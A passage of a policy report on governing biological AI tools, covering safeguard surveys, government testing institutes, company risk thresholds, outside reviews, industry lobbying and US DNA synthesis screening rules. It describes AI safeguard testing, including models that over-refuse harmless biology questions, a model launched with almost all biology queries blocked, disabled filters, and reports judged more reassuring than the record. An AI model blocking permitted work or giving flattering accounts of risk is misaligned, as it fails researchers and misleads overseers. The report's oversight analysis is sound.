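An often-repeated result of the index is that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source. The percentage almost certainly refers to the 13 Red tools, since eight out of 13 is 61.5%. Eight tools are too few to support a claim about the whole field, but officials could examine each one. The index found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers don't seem to have held back the more worrying tools.

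The index doesn't name the tools it assessed, probably to avoid helping people find tools to misuse. A government that wants to act on it must ask the researchers for the names. It should ask soon, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND plans to update the assessments continuously through its observatory, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments.

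Villalobos and Atanasov estimate in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of biological models have safeguards. They collected information on more than 360 models for Epoch AI in 2025, prioritizing recent and important ones. Their definition of safeguards included filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access.

In Epoch AI's 2026 update, 3.2% of the 1,196 models surveyed had a documented safeguard. The share was 95% among leading language models and 1.4% among the rest. Epoch AI used language models to search about 34,000 papers and extract the details. Its staff then checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard, but not every model that appeared to have none, so they may have missed some safeguards.

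Neither survey measured whether the safeguards work or established how many models need them. Almost half of the models in the later survey design proteins or small molecules, and many of these may pose little danger. The 1.4% figure is therefore good evidence that safeguards are not a normal part of publishing a biological model, but it doesn't show that the other 98.6% of models are dangerous and unprotected.

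Existing biosecurity law doesn't fill the gap. Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents and found no enforceable rule that applies to an AI-generated protein design before anyone makes the protein. Their work was a hackathon project from April 2026 without independent legal review, so an official shouldn't rely on it alone. But the American policies issued later that year don't obviously change the result, since they mostly don't regulate purely computational work.

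### What government AI institutes test

Government AI institutes have concentrated on general-purpose models. In biology, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States study how much a model could help someone do harm and how well its safeguards work. Testers want a version without safeguards when they measure capability, because refusals would hide what the model can do, but they need the product the public will use when they test the safeguards.

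Both institutes get access to models before release through voluntary agreements with companies. They can warn a company or advise ministers, but they can't order a company to delay a model. Manlangit and colleagues consider the British institute the most promising body in either country, but note that nobody yet knows whether its tests will lead to binding recommendations. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. It has had little time to use these powers, and the older institutes have more practice at testing.

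Outsiders can do some useful testing without special access. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models from ten developers responded to dangerous biological questions. The share of questions refused ranged from under 10% to almost all, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio also measured how often models refused harmless questions. Regulators should do the same, because a model can get a perfect score on dangerous questions by refusing to discuss biology at all.

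Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests has little value for a tool that takes a DNA sequence as input, and may not be enough even for a chatbot that designs proteins. According to Chan and colleagues, a language model's refusals on one benchmark poorly predicted the risk of its protein sequences. They want developers of biological models to test before release whether a model can generate hazardous sequences or predict a pathogen's virulence. They also want evaluators to check whether abilities the developer removed can return.

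Government institutes could run these tests for laboratories that can't afford them, but they would have to recruit more biologists, and some developers wouldn't want to hand over an unpublished model. Chan and colleagues describe a cryptographic method, zero-knowledge proofs, that may eventually let a developer prove that a particular model got a particular test result without revealing the model. The method still takes a great deal of computing power for large models, and it can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities beyond those tested.

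A model's danger also depends on what it is combined with. In Chan and colleagues' risk table, protein design is a moderate risk alone but a higher one for someone who can also order DNA or run an automated laboratory. The Belfer Center similarly attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. An institute that tests each tool separately could therefore approve them all without detecting the risk of using them together.

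### Controlling data and access

Several proposals start with data because a shortage of good data seems to limit biological AI more than a shortage of compute does. If only one developer filters its training data, as Evo 2's did, this offers little protection while the same data remains public. A government could instead restrict the data at its source, through research grant conditions and public database rules.

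Tiered access works best for data nobody has published yet, because people have already copied the existing databases and no government can recall the copies. Steph Guerra, who argues for tiered access, also wants large new projects to produce the data that medicine needs, Axios reports. Officials could set access rules for these projects from the start, which would be far easier than closing a database that thousands of researchers already use.

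Managed access can also apply to models. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* treats it as a range between fully open and fully closed, used alongside guardrails built into the tools. A developer might publish the weights, give them only to vetted researchers, or keep them private and let people use the model through an online service. Chan and colleagues consider this choice the most important safeguard because the others depend on it.

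Managed access would be a large change for biologists. In Epoch AI's survey, 3.8% of models were available only through a controlled online interface, while 58% had public code for running them. Managed access may also become less effective over time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose systems may become increasingly able to reproduce part of what restricted tools do.

A government could keep the burden low by applying these measures in stages. Developers would first fill in a short self-assessment about their data and the tool's purpose. RAND is building a calculator for this, which would also direct developers to voluntary safeguards. An institute would then test only the tools that looked worrying, and managed access would apply only to those it confirmed as dangerous. If the Global Risk Index is a fair guide, about a quarter of the most advanced tools, and a much smaller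 share of all tools, would need close attention. Careless or dishonest developers can give wrong answers, so the institute would also have to check a sample of the self-assessments.

### Objections from academics and open-source developers

Some researchers think the evidence is too weak to justify rules of this kind. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. This criticism was fair in December 2024, but researchers have since run a randomised laboratory trial and a computer-based study with novices, and have used AI to design working phages. The evidence on chatbots is now much better, although mixed. The objection is still reasonable for biological tools, because nobody has run a comparable trial of how much they help people. This gap is a stronger argument for testing and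 reporting duties, which produce evidence, than for broad restrictions.

Defenders of open models also point to their benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science in general adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, but they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on advanced open-weight models. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America to open AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose sharply in 2024. Restricting a dozen tools would put only a small part of these benefits at risk, though the loss could still be serious for a researcher in a poorer country who depends on one of those tools.

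Openness can also improve safety. Outside researchers discovered that data filtering had not fully removed hazardous abilities from Evo 2 and another biological model, ESM3. Public weights make such work much easier. A secretive developer might never have found the problem or admitted it. Managed access can preserve most of this benefit if it includes independent researchers, even those who intend to criticise the model.

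National rules can be useful even when developers elsewhere can publish whatever they like, because the rules still cover tools made at home. The United States and China account for most of these tools. A small country would gain less from its own rules, so it may do better to copy a larger country's tests than to invent new ones. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose common standards, not yet in place, under which developers could release a model openly only after showing that it is safe enough.

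The objection about cost is the hardest to answer. A large AI company can hire a compliance team, but a doctoral student who publishes a protein model can't, and may stop sharing it. The EU consulted the public on its guidelines for general-purpose models for only one month, in spring 2025. It invited academics, among others, but the guidelines exclude most of what academic biologists build. Rules for biological tools would mainly affect universities, so a government should expect to consult them for longer, and should pay for the testing it requires.

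## Working with AI companies that also shape the rules

Universities may need public money to test the biological tools they build. The largest AI companies can pay for their own tests, but they choose which tests to run and who sees the results. Officials who want to know what the newest models can do in biology have to rely on companies that are trying to influence the rules those officials are drafting.

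### What governments need from the companies

The British and American AI institutes can test models before release only because companies let them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the institutes' work as one layer among several, alongside public bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. A company could manage without one of these layers, but a government that lost its access would know little more about a new model than the public does.

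Companies also run most of the biological tests on their models, and outsiders often can't interpret the results. Epoch AI found in 2025 that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other kinds of test, the companies had published too little for anyone to interpret the scores. Full publication could help an attacker, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sets out draft industry norms on how much to disclose. If a government simply adopts these norms, the companies decide what it learns.

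Companies also see how people use their models. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days of use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. It didn't name the institutions or countries in its five case studies, so a health ministry reading the public report can't tell whether any of the work took place on its territory. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves that judgment to the company. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that the company blocked these users without any law requiring it to.

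A case that Anthropic disclosed on 14 August 2026 shows a risk of this dependence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological filters were not running from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

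Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But in February it published a rating of "very low" without considering these platforms, and it has now changed that rating to "low". Any government that relied on the February report had no way to find out about the omission. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the rivals' safeguards worked or the rivals haven't looked hard enough.

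### The companies' own thresholds

Each company writes the capability levels in its own frontier safety framework, and its own staff judge whether a model has reached one.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological threat. The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice that much. An internal safety group advises on such decisions, the company's leaders make them, and a board committee oversees the process.

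Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It also began with precautionary safeguards, which it added when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic later explained that it added them because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help people with a basic science background. The table summarises both companies' levels and takes its definition of CB-1 from *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy.

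| Level | What a model could do | The company's judgement | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help people with basic training to create known threats | Treated as reached from July 2025 | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Treated as reached by several models, including Mythos 5.1 | Real-time filters, limits on who is exempt from them, and protection against theft of the weights |
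| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | Not reached by Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | CB-1 safeguards continue |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with its newest model on 1 September, shows how these levels affect users. The company released the model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A biologist's access to the model's full abilities therefore depends on which version the company lets them use.

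A private company can change these limits overnight. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it intentionally launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on the filters. It later relaxed the filters. Both decisions may have been right, but they affected researchers in many countries, and neither the researchers nor their governments had a vote.

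### Judging whether a model has crossed the line

The CB-2 judgement is the harder of Anthropic's two because it concerns weapons nobody has made. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Most of the evidence came from human experts who assessed the model's advice. There were possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, replacing one or two could change the result.

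The critique also questions an automated test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. It estimates that the human participants' resources were worth two to ten times the model's. If a larger budget would have raised the model's score, the test understated what a well-funded group could get from the model. Anthropic could show whether budget matters by publishing the model's scores at several budgets.

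The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to The Next Web, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording appeared by late May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, according to a copy of the system card in *Claude Fable 5*. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

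Someone applying the threshold's old wording to Mythos 5 could reasonably conclude that the model had crossed it. Anthropic might answer that it always meant something stricter, and companies did write the first thresholds before anyone knew what such models would be like. Revising a vague threshold is sensible, but it is a problem that Anthropic wrote the new wording and applied it to its own product within weeks. A government could allow such revisions but require an outside body to apply both versions to the next model and publish both results.

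### Outside reviewers

SecureBio's 2026 review of Anthropic's unredacted risk report is the closest thing yet to an independent check on a company's judgement about biological risk. A risk report covers the company's models in general and comes out every few months, while a system card accompanies one release. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* cites SecureBio's report to show that an assessor would need all the non-public data behind the company's judgement, and answers to follow-up questions, to reach public conclusions. Anthropic has not disclosed any such review of biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although it gave outsiders a similar version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously.

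SecureBio is partly independent of the AI companies it works with. It follows published rules for assessments, based partly on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has also assessed an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release. However, it co-developed several of the biological tests that Anthropic uses, according to *SecureBio*, an unofficial summary. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* adds that it works with developers on safeguards. An organisation in this position may find it harder to notice that its own tests are poor, or to tell a partner that a safeguard doesn't work. Few groups have the expertise, so excluding SecureBio would probably make reviews worse, and it would be better to add a second reviewer who didn't build the tests.

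A review by METR shows that outsiders can publicly disagree with a company after seeing its confidential material. The review concerned the risk that AI could automate research and development, not biological risk. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that this risk was very low, and gave METR non-public evidence for the claim. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Readers can therefore follow the disagreement rather than seeing only the final text.

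Expert review before publication can support a company's claims. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of national biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, read Anthropic's September threat report before it came out, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. She said the report gave real-world evidence for concerns about misuse. Her comment is useful, but it isn't an audit, and the public can't compare what she read with the company's full records.

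Anthropic also gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages and documents and had it review the August risk report. The output described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and showed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the company's rating for misalignment risk. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. This is more candid than most corporate reporting, but a company's own product can't count as an independent reviewer.

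None of these reviews is guaranteed to happen again. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The trust had not yet done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

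### How companies influence policy

The companies' most visible intervention on biosecurity was an open letter on 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called on Congress to make screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders mandatory. The signatories also want suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace anything that gets past the checks, and want the rules to cover the machines that make DNA. They call the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed" but think the trend is clear enough for Congress to act in its current session.

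Two policy organisations, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. Quartz (2026) also lists Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, as signatories.

Within three weeks of the open letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited it in a 24 June letter to the White House science office, warning that some suppliers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records. This is good evidence that the open letter was useful to a politician. The White House's screening policy of November 2026 is much weaker evidence of influence, because President Trump had ordered the policy more than a year before the open letter.

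Companies also propose rules for themselves. Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June framework that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose incidents. It also asked governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Officials reading such proposals should check whether a national law would add to state laws such as California's or replace them, since a weak replacement could leave companies with fewer duties.

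On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. If the auditors publish their findings, the accord could still be useful because investors and legislators could act on them.

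Companies can also influence a law by endorsing it. Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the governor signed it. The law is binding on Anthropic's own industry, but supporting it required fairly little of Anthropic because the company already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires.

Lobbying is harder to follow because companies disclose little about it. Organisations that lobby the US federal government file quarterly reports naming the bills and agencies involved and the total spent, but they don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. A company could therefore publicly endorse a bill while privately working to weaken it, and its filings would look the same as a sincere supporter's. Officials can learn more by comparing these reports with the amendments that companies requested, if legislators publish them.

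### Two readings of the open letter

The signatories may simply agree that screening is a good idea. Scientists and governments recognised the problem long before today's chatbots, and DNA companies founded their screening consortium in 2009. The letter says support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, and the list of signatories supports this. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they include the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI.

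A less generous reading is that AI companies are supporting rules that burden somebody else. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes the AI executives as asking for safeguards against a threat their own technology helped create. The letter contains no duties for AI developers. Screening would also make it less dangerous if an AI company's safeguards failed, because someone with harmful instructions would still have to get the DNA. That benefits the public but reduces the pressure for strict rules on models.

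The industry that would pay for the rules also signed, which doesn't fit the simple version of this reading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) stresses that leaders of American DNA manufacturers are among the signatories. These manufacturers may have commercial reasons for their support, though, because many large suppliers already screen voluntarily and a mandatory rule would impose the same costs on competitors that don't. The cost would then fall mainly on suppliers that don't screen now and on makers of benchtop machines, so it would be useful to know how many of those companies signed.

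What the AI companies do about rules for themselves would be better evidence than the letter. It would support the generous reading if they backed binding biological tests for their own models with the same energy, and the other reading if they told legislators that DNA screening makes such tests unnecessary. An offer to pay for free screening software for small suppliers would also support the generous reading, because the company would be accepting part of the cost. Records of private meetings would be the most direct evidence, but governments rarely publish them in enough detail.

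Anthropic's June framework supports the generous reading, at least for Anthropic, because it includes duties for developers. But it is only a proposal, and a company can safely propose rules it doesn't expect to pass. For now the evidence fits mixed motives. DNA screening is worth having whatever the companies' motives, and an official should accept their support without treating it as a substitute for rules on AI models.

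### Who pays for outside expertise

A government that doesn't want to rely on companies can turn to think tanks and specialist non-profits, but a few donors pay for much of their work. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its published grants include money for RAND, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI's biosecurity work and the Institute for Progress, which co-organised the open letter.

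AI companies also pay for some of the research, both through Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab and separately. Anthropic says in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum with Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder.

Criticism of this concentration doesn't depend on any donor dictating results. A donor who cares most about global catastrophes will tend to fund people who already think those are the main problem. Researchers who would rather study laboratory accidents or livestock disease may find less money, and some will leave the field. Officials who consult three think tanks may hear the same view from each without realising that they share a donor. This affects poorer countries more, because a foundation in California may not share their health ministries' priorities.

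Supporters of the donors reply that governments left the work undone. Cuts to American biosecurity staff strengthen this argument, since foundations now pay for expertise that the White House used to have on staff. The donors also publish many of their grants, while most companies disclose less about their policy spending. The research the donors support doesn't all reach the same conclusions. Epoch AI, another organisation that Coefficient Giving has funded, published the sceptical analysis of companies' biological tests.

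The replies defend individual studies convincingly, but they don't address the worry about which questions get asked. Withdrawing the money would make that problem worse unless someone else paid. Funders with different interests could sponsor studies together, as a company and a biosecurity foundation did for the laboratory study, since one might prefer a reassuring result and the other an alarming one. Public money matters most for subjects that neither would choose. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. The field is growing quickly, so a government that starts funding now could still affect what these organisations study.

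### Practical safeguards

An official can require anyone who advises on the strategy to disclose their interests before the first meeting. The disclosure should cover shares, recent employers, research grants, who funds the adviser's organisation, and free access to models. Free access counts because an academic who depends on a company's goodwill for it has an interest even if the company pays them nothing. An interest shouldn't disqualify an adviser, because most people who know the subject have one, but advisers shouldn't lead the work on a rule that affects their funder.

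A law, or at least a contract with penalties, is needed to guarantee testers access. The government should choose the testers, because a company that picks its own can stop inviting the strict ones. Testers need a minimum period before release, the data behind the company's own conclusions, and the model without its safeguards. All developers could pay into a common fund for this work, so that no single company is a tester's main customer. The companies will worry about leaks, with some reason, but secure facilities can reduce that risk. A small country could negotiate to send a specialist to a larger country's institute, which would cost less than building its own.

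Reviewers should also be free to publish their disagreement. METR's review is a good model because it includes the reasons, the kinds of evidence the reviewer saw and a record of later changes. Some biological details will have to stay secret, but a government security official should decide which ones, because a company could redact criticism along with the dangerous parts. Advisory committees should publish minority opinions in the same way, so that ministers know if, for example, two of seven experts don't think a model is safe enough.

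Limits on moving between a regulator and a company are the hardest to get right. US law already bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but it may not cover the technical staff who test models and know how a regulator works. A government could ban those staff from handling their new employer's dealings with the institute for a similar period. People who join the regulator from a company should sell their shares in it and stay out of decisions about it for a year or two. A total ban on such moves would do more harm than good, because few people understand both AI and biology, and companies can pay them much more than a ministry can. A government that imposes long restrictions and pays low salaries may fail to hire anyone who can check the companies' work.

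## Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Many policies on AI and biology rely on screening DNA orders, because a digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule. Another reason is that screening applies whichever AI model a customer used, if any, while an AI company's safeguards apply only to its own models. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a newsletter article from September 2026, describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge of biology and the ability to use it.

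An attacker needs more than DNA, however. Most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed even with all the materials supplied. Screening probably matters most for people skilled enough to use what they order.

### A screened order, step by step

*Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) describes how a supplier should handle an order for a gene from a dangerous virus when the customer is, for example, a university researcher developing a diagnostic test. Mackelprang wrote it for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American partnership of companies, universities and government.

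The supplier first confirms the identity of any new customer and checks their name, institution and country against lists of parties it may not sell to. It also asks who will use the DNA and whether the order contains a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A researcher who declares such a sequence and sends evidence of a legitimate purpose can avoid questions later.

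Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Deciding what belongs in these databases is difficult. Officials have mostly worked from lists of regulated organisms, but much of a dangerous bacterium's DNA serves ordinary functions such as metabolism. Mackelprang would include a gene from a bacterium or fungus only if experiments have shown that it causes or worsens disease, which would keep many harmless orders from being flagged. She also wanted the government to move within 18 months from lists of organisms towards judging sequences by the hazard they pose. This matters more as AI designs depart from known sequences.

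If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order. The reviewer looks for evidence that the customer has a good reason to want the sequence, such as a record of relevant research or approval from the university. If the reviewer can't establish a good reason, the supplier should refuse the order. This review is the expensive part of screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019), a Californian broadcaster, that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed fairly fixed, because a possible match takes up a highly paid employee's time.

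Suppliers don't report every order they refuse. Mackelprang advises them to contact the FBI when the review leaves concerns unresolved and the customer may be about to break the law, knowingly or not. She notes that suppliers interpret this very differently, so one may report an order that another would only decline. Finally, the supplier keeps a record, which investigators can use if something goes wrong later.

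When Mackelprang wrote in June 2025, the sequence check was the only screening step with an agreed way to measure performance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, had developed a set of test sequences, and the industry broadly accepted its criteria for a pass. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, was preparing to run tests of this kind, as were IBBIS and SecureDNA, two non-profits that work on screening.

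The way an assessor tests a supplier also affects what the result means. In a proficiency test, the supplier screens a prepared set of sequences and the assessor marks the answers. This measures the software but not how staff treat real customers. An auditor can examine everything, including record-keeping and computer security, but has to trust that the records are accurate. EBRC was also running stress tests, in which a trusted outside group places realistic orders and observes the response. These tests come closest to normal business. However, a supplier could report a test order to the FBI, so the testers need assurances from the bureau.

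### From voluntary practice to federal policy

In 2002 scientists showed that they could make poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups took the first steps to prevent misuse, and by the mid-2000s had developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use. According to a report by JCVI, a genomics research institute, a federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government issue guidelines. Suppliers meanwhile formed consortia and agreed on common practices.

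Supporters of the voluntary approach thought law would be too slow. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that industry guidelines encouraged by government would work better than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to change as technology changes. The argument was plausible, but the government's voluntary guidance was also slow to change. The health department issued it in 2010 and didn't finalise a revision until 2023, while the industry updated its own standards in 2017.

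Few people had a say in the 2010 guidance. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) records that the department invited comments on a draft for 60 days and received 22 responses. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also hosted a meeting about the guidance. Anyone could comment, so people don't seem to have been excluded, but few outside the trade would have known that the subject concerned them.

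Gronvall argued in 2019 that every researcher with federal funding should have to buy from suppliers that follow the guidelines. Companies that paid to follow them would then gain customers instead of losing them to cheaper rivals. The Biden administration adopted this idea in its 2024 framework, which the White House science office, OSTP, presented as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Suppliers attested to their own compliance in a statement that someone with authority in the company had to sign and renew every January.

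The framework had hardly begun to work when President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, because OSTP had given researchers a grace period until April. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an official notice, stated only that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that the page would then be updated.

The 2024 framework nevertheless set a further deadline. From 13 October 2026, suppliers were supposed to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble an entry on a list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this. The White House replaced the whole framework three weeks after the deadline. Suppliers that had prepared for the change can probably still use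 that work, but they had little reason to trust the government's next deadline.

### The policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) of 5 November 2026 replaces the 2024 framework. Like the framework, it applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient. All recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers".

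NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify. It must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the single letters of DNA or RNA, to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework was already due to lower its minimum from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

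A screener is the organisation that checks the sequence, which may not be the company that makes the DNA. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that NIST will write the standards and verify that screeners meet them, while the health and agriculture departments keep a public list of Adherent Suppliers. Suppliers, machine makers and resellers can meet the conditions jointly, so a small company can use an outside screener instead of building its own screening system.

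NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test screeners and suppliers by trying to find their weaknesses. This testing is the largest improvement on the 2024 framework, under which a company's own signature was the main evidence that it screened properly. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve, and NIST will standardise the reporting procedures. That should reduce the differences between companies that Mackelprang described.

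A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there is no order for a supplier to check. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions NIST has verified.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. The government has linked compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to control purchases centrally, though such large penalties may also discourage people from reporting honest mistakes. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

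### What the critics object to

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers what three scientists told *Science* about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but objected that some of its important wording is vague and that it covers only researchers with federal funding. He hopes suppliers will choose to screen everybody.

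NTI makes the same objection about coverage and explains why suppliers may not screen every order voluntarily. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen all of them, but it doesn't have to. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The White House wrote that agencies should apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but gave no means of achieving this.

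Gronvall is concerned about benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The new requirements apply to new machines, and the White House encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Earlier federal recommendations may partly address this without anyone having to replace older machines. They called for manufacturers to sell the proprietary chemicals for their machines only to legitimate customers, even if nobody had checked the buyer when the machine was first sold, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They also called for manufacturers to track machines that change hands.

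NIST's budget may be the most serious problem, because almost every other part of the policy depends on NIST's work. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy told *Science* that it has a lot to do in a short time with no certainty about the money. In 2025, Mackelprang estimated that a proper test of customer screening would take 12 to 18 months to develop if NIST and its partners had adequate resources. The policy allows about 11 months from publication until it takes full effect. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the purchasing rule or accept suppliers that nobody has properly tested.

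A later president can also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's. Before the new policy came out, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that companies will hesitate to invest in screening if the rules may change with each administration. It said Congress should therefore write the funding requirement into law. Gronvall argues more broadly that screening is only one measure among many. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which help in any pandemic.

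### Two bills in Congress

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing biosecurity powers and start to fill the gaps.

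The main difference from the November policy is that screening would be required regardless of who pays for the research. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that the bill covers every supplier selling to US customers and provides for audits and adversarial testing. The table shows how far the bill would go beyond earlier measures.

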